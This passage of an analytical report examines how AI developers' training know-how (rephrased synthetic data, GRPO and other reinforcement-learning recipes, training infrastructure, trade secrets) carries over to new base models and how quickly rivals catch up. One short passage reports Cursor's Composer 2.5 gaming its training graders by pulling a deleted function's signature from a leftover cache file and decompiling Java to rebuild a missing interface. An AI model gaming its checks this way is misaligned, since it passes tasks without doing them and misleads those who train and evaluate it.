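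The studies disagree about the threshold, but all of them place it well below the size of leading models. A developer therefore has little reason to regenerate rephrased text just because a stronger model is available, though it may want to if someone finds a better way to rewrite the documents. Tables, maths problems, FAQs and tutorials made better training text than earlier styles of synthetic data in the Gemma experiments. Secret instructions for the rewriting model can therefore be more valuable than access to a powerful one.

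Synthetic text probably loses its training value sooner when the model writing it must supply the knowledge or reasoning itself, as in worked solutions to hard problems. A stronger model can solve problems that an older one got wrong, and a new model learns little from solutions it could already write. None of these rephrasing experiments tests this. Correct solutions stay correct, so an old collection could still help train a small model long after it has stopped helping the largest ones.

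## Does reinforcement-learning know-how carry over to a new base model?

A developer that adopts a new base model has to do its reinforcement learning again, because the changes that training made to the old weights don't fit the new ones. This can take most of the compute used to make a model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, a coding model, went into training that the software company Cursor added to another developer's base model. If Cursor switches to a different base model, it can still reuse what it learned about how to do that training.

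### How a model learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and updates change the model's weights to make the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. For a coding agent, each attempt is a whole working session. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks AI ran the inference for Cursor's training, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a session may have about 50 turns and that the model may try the same task 16 or even 128 times.

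The update rule, its settings, the environments and the training software might each survive a change of base model. The update rule is the formula that turns scores into changes to the weights, and its settings include the number of attempts per task. Each environment is a task with the files and tools the model needs and a grader to score the result. The software runs the model in these environments, calculates the updates and sends the new weights to the machines that make the next attempts.

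Academic papers mostly study the update rule. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, argues in Latent Space's *From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025) that the real innovation is in where the data comes from. RLHF and training on maths problems use the same family of update rules, but a correct answer to an equation is much harder to dispute than a person's preference between two replies. A developer can therefore train longer against the maths score before the model starts learning the grader's mistakes.

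### DeepSeek's GRPO, from 2024 to V4

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. An older rule, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well each attempt should go. GRPO saves that model's memory by comparing each attempt with other attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

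Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model solves a task in 4 of 16 attempts, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

This formula doesn't depend on the model's architecture or size, so it is easy to reuse. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's work, DeepSeek used GRPO to post-train V3 and again for the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1, which share V3's base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes two fixes to GRPO. DeepSeek corrected a biased estimate, used to limit how far the model drifts from a reference copy during training. It also began skipping failed attempts that came from a version of the model too different from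 the current one.

V4 was a harder test of carry-over because its base model was new. *DeepSeek-V4* still uses GRPO, with settings close to those in DeepSeek's earlier work, but the stages around it changed more. As before, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and agent work. It then used on-policy distillation in place of V3.2's further stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. In on-policy distillation, the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would give each next token. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists this way, and reports avoiding the loss of ability that often comes from mixing tasks or averaging weights.

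The graders for open-ended tasks changed too. V4 judges attempts itself against written criteria, rather than using a separate reward model as in RLHF, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The criteria can carry over to the next model, but the skill of applying them is in V4's weights.

DeepSeek built V4's reinforcement-learning software on the V3.2 framework, adding support for million-token attempts and for interruptions. With any base model, restarting interrupted attempts from the beginning gradually teaches the model to write shorter answers, because short answers are more likely to finish before the next interruption. DeepSeek's software instead saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one saved.

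### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

DeepSeek's reports show what the company kept, but not how much each part contributed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

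Two hypothetical methods show why the ceiling and the speed need to be measured separately. Both start at a pass rate of 0.2 and have B = 1. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there from its starting rate after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.6 and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The quick method leads by 0.35 to 0.28 after 1,000 hours, but the slow method leads by 0.52 to 0.48 after 16,000. No amount of compute will get the quick method past 0.5, so above that pass rate the slow method's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

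Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe similar to GRPO and changed one choice at a time on a model with 8 billion weights. They then varied the scale of training.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer loss (CISPO or GSPO) instead of DAPO, a GRPO variant | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Larger batches | Raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress |
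| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress |
| Making attempts and updating weights at the same time (PipelineRL) | Much faster learning, with nearly the same ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then undid each choice in turn. Most of these runs had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to the DAPO loss, for example, reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. A choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore only speed up a strong one, much as the gains from changes to the transformer depended on the rest of the model.

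The ScaleRL recipe carried over from the 8-billion-weight model to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Training stayed stable, and a curve fitted to Scout's first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted its results up to 45,000. But Khatri and colleagues could not reuse the smaller model's curve, because Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

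The high-precision final layer also had different effects on the two models within ScaleRL, hardly mattering for the smaller one but helping Scout. A developer that had simplified its recipe after testing only the smaller model would have removed something that helped its next base model. Two base models, trained mostly on maths, are a small sample, but this is still the most careful test of a whole recipe.

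### When a task has nothing left to teach

Environments lose value for a different reason. If the model now solves the earlier task in all 16 attempts, the group's average score is 1. Every attempt matches that average, so GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 attempts fail.

The share of useful groups falls quickly as a task gets easy. If attempts are independent, the chance that a group of 16 includes both successes and failures is:

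| Model's chance of solving the task in one attempt | Chance that the group is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | more than 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

The useless groups take as much compute to generate as the useful ones, so at a 99% success rate, about 85% of the generation compute is wasted. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waste by permanently dropping any task the model had solved at least 90% of the time.

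A better base model can make a collection of easy tasks obsolete before reinforcement learning begins, but it can also make hard tasks useful for the first time. A task that the old model solved once in a thousand attempts taught it almost nothing, but the same task becomes excellent training material if the new model solves it once in ten. So developers have a good reason to keep the tasks their last model failed.

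Some graders also score things other than correctness, and GRPO can then exaggerate small differences between correct attempts. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task succeed, but eight of them lose 0.01 points for being slightly too long. GRPO divides each attempt's distance from the mean score by the standard deviation, which here is only 0.005, so the two halves get advantages of +1 and −1, as if half the attempts had failed. Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation for this reason, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Khatri and colleagues found that this choice made little difference, but they scored maths answers, whereas Cursor also rewards coding style, communication and speed. So the best setting can depend on the grader, even when the base model stays the same.

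Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. One method of creating them starts from a working program with a large set of tests. An agent deletes a feature while keeping the rest of the program working, and the model being trained has to rebuild it. Cursor uses the tests for that feature to grade the result.

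Stronger models also got better at cheating on these tasks. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. An environment can stop being useful for training even if the task is still hard, because the model has learned to get around the grader.

Developers can get more out of old tasks by combining them. If a model solves each of two independent problems 95% of the time, it solves both about 90% of the time, which raises the share of useful groups from 56% to 81%. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on a standard set of 12,000 maths problems, then continued with harder problems made by combining them. The first round of combined problems raised the model's score on a maths competition test by 9.7 points. After further rounds,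 the model reached 37.9% and beat several models twice its size that had trained on a larger set of problems.

Methods for making and checking tasks should therefore outlast any particular set of tasks. They may also be easier to keep secret. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, talked freely about the training software but declined to describe the reward signal.

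### Cursor's changes of base model

Cursor's models come close to a natural experiment, because the company kept developing one reinforcement-learning system while changing the base model. When Composer 1 came out in October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Cursor hadn't disclosed its base model. Composer 1.5 used the same base with 20 times as much reinforcement learning, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor first continued pre-training it on mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning.

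Cursor tested all of these models with its own tools. CursorBench consists of real tasks from Cursor's engineers, and the other two tests are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

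Before Cursor trained it, Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as Composer 1.5 on the public tests, so a newer base model had nearly eliminated the advantage of Cursor's earlier training on those tests. But on Cursor's own tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored below even Composer 1. Cursor's training then raised that score by 25 points, which is good evidence that Cursor's know-how still worked on the new base model.

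The comparison has several weaknesses. The 25 points include the effect of continued pre-training, and nobody ran the same training without the lessons from Composer 1 and 1.5. Outsiders also can't tell how much the old and new base models had in common. Kimi's developer reported that Kimi scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual with the developer's own tools, almost the same as Composer 2. Some of the apparent gain on that test may therefore come from Composer being adapted to Cursor's tools.

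In a smaller experiment, Cursor made three versions of a Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights, each with a different amount of extra pre-training, then applied the same reinforcement-learning run to each. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards afterwards. The same recipe therefore worked on all three versions and produced better results when the base model was better, though these versions were much more alike than Kimi K2.5 and its predecessor probably were.

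Cursor kept the general design of its training software. Cursor's *Composer* describes a system built with the open-source packages PyTorch and Ray, in which the model makes attempts and learns from them at the same time. The attempts run in isolated virtual computers adapted from Cursor's own product. Composer 2's system has the same basic parts and keeps a technique from Composer 1.5 in which the model learns to summarise its own work when it runs out of context. These parts depend on the product and on the nature of long coding tasks, neither of which changed with the base model.

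The code closest to the model needed more work. Cursor's earlier software divided the model among chips in a way that couldn't easily support larger mixture-of-experts models, so the company redesigned it. Cursor also had to deal with rounding differences. Kimi K2.5 picks eight of 384 experts for each token, and the software that generates attempts rounds numbers slightly differently from the software that updates the weights. A tiny difference can change which experts are picked, so that the update changes weights that weren't used in the attempt. Cursor has the generating software record its choices and the updating software reuse them, with a check for implausible ones. A model without separate experts wouldn't need this fix.

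A shortcut that remains safe in one number format can break training in another. Since Composer 1, Cursor had used a fast approximation for division when converting numbers to an 8-bit format. When it used a similar shortcut with a 4-bit format for Composer 2, training broke down after about a hundred steps.

Cursor's next change of base was larger. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the company was training a model from scratch with SpaceX instead of building on an open-source one. This was apparently Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training in realistic environments, as before, but on other work as well as coding. Engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the environment. Cursor estimates that some environments would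 have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and cites the agents' work as one way its previous model sped up development of the next. The announcement doesn't mention the update rule or its settings, so it is better evidence that Cursor's environment-building methods carried over than that its whole recipe did.

### How much pre-training reasoning methods can replace

The most valuable know-how is probably the methods behind reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly 10×. For example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods would match the result of $200 million of pre-training and $2 million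 of ordinary post-training. Epoch AI bases the 10× figure on limited data and notes that it varies with the test. The figure also excludes the cost of the experiments needed to make the methods work.

The same article suggests that the methods did not immediately carry over to the largest base models. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI argues that OpenAI applied the new post-training to a smaller model because it wasn't ready to apply it at GPT-4.5's scale. Larger models take more time and compute to run in environments, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good training tasks. The methods could work in principle on a larger model but be unusable there until the environments and software improved.

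The saving also depends on post-training staying cheap. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, by Khatri and colleagues' figures. If the developer in Epoch AI's example had to raise its post-training budget from $2 million to $20 million to keep improving, the total would rise from $22 million to $40 million, and the saving over the original $202 million would fall from about ninefold to fivefold. A developer that uses reasoning methods on one model and again on its successor keeps the tenfold gain but doesn't get a second one.

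## How much training infrastructure survives a change of scale or hardware?

When Cursor changed its base model, it kept the general design of its reinforcement-learning software but had to rebuild the code closest to the model. Pre-training software follows a similar pattern. A new base model is usually trained on more chips, newer chips or both, and either change can make working code slow or unusable.

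### What the software does

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. A common set-up with AdamW stores about 16 bytes of training state per weight, made up of the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes for its training state alone, the combined memory of 200 Nvidia H100 chips.

The software splits the work over thousands of chips in several ways at once. It can divide each large matrix among a few chips, which then exchange partial results many times per training step. It can also put different layers on different chips, or give separate passages of text to separate groups of chips and combine their gradients at the end of each step.

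The best combination depends on which chips can exchange data quickly. Meta's H100 servers closely linked eight chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes newer racks at Meta's Ohio training cluster in which 72 chips act as a single accelerator. Software that keeps the most frequent exchanges within groups of eight would still run on these racks, but it would leave most of the fast connections unused.

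Kernels, the lowest level of training infrastructure, are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular kind of chip. Meta (2024) described training jobs as closely tied to the hardware, which varied greatly even within the company.

The software also has to recover from failures, so it regularly saves the training state in a checkpoint. If a chip fails, the whole job usually stops. Once the chip is repaired or replaced, every chip resumes from the last checkpoint.

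### Why more chips need faster recovery

While training its Muse Wonder models, Meta had about one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The table applies this rate to jobs of different sizes and assumes, for illustration, that each recovery takes 10 minutes.

| Chips in the job | Average working time between interruptions | Share of time lost to recovery |
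|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 5% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | 78% |

A recovery system that works well on 16,384 chips would therefore be hopeless on a million, the number Meta eventually plans for Prometheus.

More reliable hardware hasn't solved this problem. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. That is one per 51,000 GPU-hours, about the same rate as for Muse Wonder, although Meta may have counted interruptions differently. Firmware fixes have since raised the Prometheus figure above 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption. If the failure rate per chip stays constant, a developer that uses ten times as many chips has to cut the time lost per failure to a tenth to keep the same share of time lost to failures.

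For Llama 3, Meta shortened start-up and checkpointing times and built its own diagnostic tools. Automation handled all but three of the interruptions. Muse Wonder's pre-training spent more than 85% of its time on useful work, a measure called goodput. Automatic recovery is still the right approach, but it has to get faster each time the cluster grows.

### GPT-4.5 needed a new stack

OpenAI had to make a larger change for GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model yet in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). In a recorded discussion that OpenAI released in April 2025, excerpted by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same stack as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough compute, so the team spread the run over several and changed how it managed the training state.

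Connections between clusters are usually slower than those within one, so a program designed for fast data exchange between all chips can spend much of its time waiting. Meta faced a similar problem with Prometheus, which covers several buildings. Meta (2026) describes a new network layer that connects chips across data centres and joins two different kinds of internal network. A layer like this can extend the life of older equipment by connecting networks the company already has.

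Tootoonchian said GPT-4.5's stack was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance, designed together with the training job. Tootoonchian also wanted the network to handle its own faults without the training program having to respond. Another comment in the discussion was that 10 million GPUs will one day work on the same AI system, but that not all parts of it will necessarily communicate. If so, even the practice of keeping every chip synchronized may not last.

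Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so some of the software for very large pre-training runs may have been of little immediate use, even though it worked. How long infrastructure stays useful depends partly on what the developer decides to train next.

### Retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people

In the same discussion, the team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, which had taken a much larger group the first time. OpenAI had already done something similar with GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's class that used much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 programme. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI was using results from the programme in a smaller model nine months before it released GPT-4.5.

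The software used to train GPT-4 was inadequate for a much larger model, but the work on that larger model made GPT-4 easy to retrain. Experience with infrastructure seems to carry over much less well to larger models than to models of the same size or smaller. A developer that trains many mid-sized models could benefit from that experience for years, while one that always trains at the largest scale it can will keep running into new problems.

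The estimate of five to ten people was a quick guess in conversation, and it presumably leaves out everyone who maintains the chips, networks and shared software that such a team would use. A member of the team said that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. Rivals get that knowledge as soon as a model is released.

Much of the remaining experience is in diagnosing problems. The team had built systems to distinguish hardware faults from corrupted data, machine learning mistakes and timing errors in the code. Even so, about half the problems that looked very bad turned out to be harmless. Stopping a huge run for every alarm would be very expensive, but ignoring a real problem could ruin the model.

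One fault crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it was easy to dismiss. The team kept looking and traced it to an ordinary summing function in PyTorch, a public machine-learning library. The fix is of no further use once PyTorch includes it, but the habit of investigating rare crashes is useful on any cluster.

Experience can also let a team start a training run before all the software works. Early in the GPT-4.5 run, training was much slower than predicted. As the team kept fixing the software during the run, the estimated time to completion fell from roughly two years to a practical length. A less experienced team might reasonably have abandoned the run or waited until the software was ready.

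### The ceiling on any one set-up

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that systems work can save a great deal on a particular set-up, but that these savings can't keep multiplying. Byrnes guesses that, with the chips and training method fixed, engineers might make a crude first version 20 times as fast. Many months later, after the easy improvements, perhaps another 3× speedup would remain. A program that uses 40% of a chip's top speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on that chip unless it does fewer operations. When the developer buys new chips or connects more of them, utilisation often falls and engineers must redo much of the work.

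FlashAttention, a widely used set of attention kernels, has gone through this cycle several times. Attention compares tokens with one another, which produces a very large grid of scores. Older code wrote the whole grid to the chip's main memory and read it back, so the chip spent much of its time moving data. The first FlashAttention, in 2022, divided the grid into tiles small enough for the fast memory beside the processing units. It keeps running totals instead of storing the full grid, and gives the same answer. Byrnes notes that this alone made some training set-ups about three times as fast and sped up others by less.

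The second version, in 2023, divided the work better among a chip's processing units, but it reached only about 35% of the top speed of the newer H100, according to its developers. In 2024 they wrote a third version for the H100, which reached about 75% by moving data and doing arithmetic at the same time. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, roughly doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but did not similarly speed up the circuits that calculate exponentials, which attention also needs. The fourth version therefore calculates some exponentials with ordinary multiplication and addition.

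All four versions work in tiles, but the code has needed major changes for each new kind of chip because the slowest part of the calculation kept changing. A developer that had kept the original method secret could have gone on using it, but only by paying engineers to rewrite the code.

### Fewer bits per number

Lower-precision arithmetic has a simpler limit because, as Byrnes points out, no number format can have less than one bit. Developers once did most training calculations with 16-bit numbers, and newer chips can also use 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Each halving of the bit count lets a chip move twice as many numbers in the same time and usually about doubles its top speed. Only four halvings are possible from 16 bits, so the gain would end at about 16× even if models could learn with one-bit numbers.

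Using fewer bits also takes new engineering, because rounding errors grow. In one common 4-bit format, the largest value is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5. To fit larger numbers, software divides each block of numbers by a shared scaling factor. If a block contains 60 and 1, dividing by 10 gives 6 and 0.1, and the 0.1 rounds to zero. Smaller blocks reduce these losses because fewer numbers share a factor with an unusually large one.

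DeepSeek used this idea when it trained V3 with 8-bit arithmetic. Its chips had no built-in support for separate scaling factors on small blocks, so DeepSeek wrote software to apply them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, announced before V3 came out, have block scaling built in. The method still works on these chips, but much of the special code is no longer needed. Cursor's failed 4-bit shortcut suggests that experience with one format may not apply to the next.

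### Making larger models possible

These gains look modest when measured as cost savings. Gundlach compares the original training of GPT-2's largest version in 2019, which cost up to about $50,000, with a $672 replication by Karpathy in 2024. The hardware cost per operation had fallen roughly 11-fold, and the replication needed about a third as many operations. These two changes would cut the cost to about $1,500, so better use of the chips explains the remaining factor of about 2.25. Gundlach warns that the true gain could be much larger or almost nothing, because of possible errors in the prices and in the estimate of GPT-2's training.

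But Gundlach argues that much of this work is "enabling rather than directly cost-reducing", because it allows developers to train models that would otherwise be impractical. FlashAttention, for example, avoids storing the full grid of attention scores. For a passage of 128,000 tokens, that grid has about 16 billion entries and takes 33 gigabytes at two bytes each, for a single attention head in a single layer. A large model has many heads and layers, so code that stores the grids would run out of memory long before its slowness mattered. A compute-equivalent gain can't measure this benefit, because a larger budget of operations wouldn't fix the lack of memory.

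Byrnes and Gundlach are both right, because they answer different questions. The ceiling limits how much cheaper a given training run can become. The same work can still determine whether a run ten times larger is possible, and some architectural insights save more at that scale. Software for training across several clusters may therefore save nothing in a small experiment but still be essential to the next model. Its value is hard to test in advance, because the faults it prevents may appear only when training uses tens of thousands of chips.

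### Code that works on more than one chip

Developers can make low-level code last longer by writing it in a language that isn't tied to one manufacturer's hardware. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes kernels that Meta wrote in such a language, Helion. On Nvidia's GB300 chips, they ran 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as kernels written specially for Nvidia hardware. The same code also ran on AMD's MI350, with similar improvements. Users can automatically search for the fastest version on their own chips, which replaces some manual rewriting.

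This is evidence that a change of chip doesn't always require new kernels. But total throughput on the AMD chips improved by only 3%, probably because the kernels cover a small part of the model's work. They perform operations such as rescaling numbers and encoding word positions, and Meta wrote them for running a finished model. Training software also has to coordinate chips, save checkpoints and handle failures. Meta also has an interest in promoting Helion, a language it helped create.

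OpenAI took a similar approach for GPT-4.5. According to Lockwood's excerpts, the team mostly used kernels written in Triton, another language that hides many of the chip's details, and fell back on ordinary PyTorch for minor operations. A company can keep such code through some hardware changes while still replacing the software that connects the clusters.

### Meta's rebuild between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

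Meta reported a much more drastic replacement. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that the company had rebuilt its AI stack from scratch in nine months, with "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines" (The Next Web, 2026). The first result was Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the new recipe can match the capabilities of Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

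Meta calculated that tenfold gain by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models and comparing the number of training operations needed to reach a given level of performance. The comparison leaves out the new infrastructure, because software that recovers from failures sooner or uses chips more fully saves time and money but doesn't change the number of operations. Meta attributes the gain to architecture, optimization and data curation, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Infrastructure could still have been as important to the project as those three.

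The old software was only one reason to start again. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth explained that Meta had put all its promising research into Llama 3. Normally, some researchers improve the current model while others explore entirely new approaches for later ones. Meta had unknowingly used up the second group's work, and Llama 4 fell behind on mixture-of-experts and reasoning. Because Llama 3 was a good model, the problem became visible only when the company needed a successor.

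Meta also created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang in June 2025 and recruited many outside researchers. A new team may replace code that still works because it prefers its own methods. The new researchers also brought experience from their previous jobs, which probably helps explain how Meta could rebuild so much in nine months. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can replace its stack quickly, but it only weakly supports the claim that the old stack had become useless.

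"From scratch" probably also exaggerates how much changed. The announcement doesn't identify the code that Meta kept, but some of the company's physical designs lasted. Lee and colleagues describe Prometheus racks that hold Nvidia's GB200 chips and use Open Rack V3, a design Meta published in 2022. The cluster already has two generations of Nvidia hardware, with a third on the way, so its software has to work on several kinds of chip at once.

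Meta intends the new stack to last through several models. Fortune (2026) reports that Muse Spark was the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company tests its approach on one generation before training a larger one. Six months later, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented the Muse Wonder series as the next step.

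## How long does an insight stay exclusive to one developer?

Researchers who left other companies for Meta in 2025 took their experience with them, so their previous employers probably lost some of their lead. A developer may not notice that an insight has stopped being exclusive, because it still works as well as before.

### How rivals learn a method

Publication ends exclusivity immediately, but only for what the developer publishes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Anyone can download these models and study their architecture, but the developers' methods for choosing and cleaning text stay private.

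Insights also spread when researchers talk to each other and change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip and staff moves among the ways that small developers learn from large ones, and gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer. Large companies also learn from smaller rivals and universities by reading their publications and recruiting their researchers, helped by being able to pay more.

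A released product also reveals some information. Users can see how fast a model is, what it costs and what it does well, and can question it at length. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. Rivals can also train their own models on a model's answers, a form of distillation. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

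Distillation, or training on another model's answers, copies some of that model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. For example, a company could use Claude's answers to make its own model better at coding without learning how Anthropic trained Claude. Distillation can therefore make a training insight less valuable even if it stays secret. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute followers need by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

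Independent discovery is harder to see from outside. Developers read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same problems, so several may find the same solution without any leak. A thief doesn't have to wait to discover the solution, but must understand it and be able to use it.

### What trade-secret law allows

American law treats these routes differently. Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, explains that a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. Protection has no fixed end date, but the law forbids only misappropriation, such as getting the secret through bribery, fraud or trespass, or revealing it in breach of a duty of confidence. One court treated photographing a half-built factory from the air as an improper way to learn a secret.

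A rival may freely use a method that it discovers independently or reverse-engineers from a product it bought lawfully. Employees who leave must keep specific secrets, but they can take their general knowledge and skill with them. Courts find the two hard to tell apart, though research judgement is surely mostly general knowledge and skill. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also bans agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

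Fromer argues that cloud computing has made the right to reverse engineer much less useful. A programmer could once take apart software bought on a disc, but customers who use a model through a chat window never receive the program. Even a downloaded model doesn't show how it was trained. So rivals can legally work out a training method, but they usually have to do it through their own experiments.

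### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of rivals catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think privately before answering, and that it did better on reasoning tasks the longer it thought. Rivals then knew that the approach worked and roughly how the model was trained, but not which tasks, graders and settings OpenAI had used, or how much compute.

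Outsiders guessed at the rest. The newsletter Interconnects said that OpenAI had certainly trained o1 with a kind of search based on reinforcement learning, and that several models might work together to produce each answer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observers thought that o1 had learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning written by people. A rival acting on the first guess would build a search system, while one acting on the second would pay experts to write out solutions.

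DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, and published the weights and a description of the method. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek had a head start because it had published GRPO, the update rule it used for R1, months before o1 came out. The main thing DeepSeek learned from o1 may have been that this kind of training deserved far more compute.

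DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave no details. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the machine-learning engineer Lewis Tunstall couldn't rule this out, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe was good enough without it. For exclusivity, the replications seem to matter more than how DeepSeek arrived at the recipe, because once it had published a method that others could repeat, OpenAI no longer had the only known way to train a strong reasoning model.

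The 130 days are the time between the two public releases. OpenAI must have had its method some time before its September 2024 release, and DeepSeek before its January 2025 release, because each had to train and test its model first. The gap between the two discoveries could be longer or shorter than 130 days. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the methods are the same, and R1 might use a different one that gives similar results.

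R1's scores may also overstate how far DeepSeek had caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. This is too sweeping, but it is a fair warning against treating a few test results as proof of a full reproduction.

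AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a second case, in which the followers had much less money. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because one group's success persuades others to make a serious effort.

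Both cases suggest that a major insight can stay exclusive for less than a year after a developer releases a product that depends on it. But the sample is biased, because it can't include methods that companies are still hiding, and because famous breakthroughs attract the most imitators. A trick for cleaning text that no customer would notice could easily stay exclusive for longer.

### Looking for "secret sauce" in 809 models

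Another approach is to look for companies whose models do better than their compute and release dates would predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this at MIT with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted this equation:

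log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

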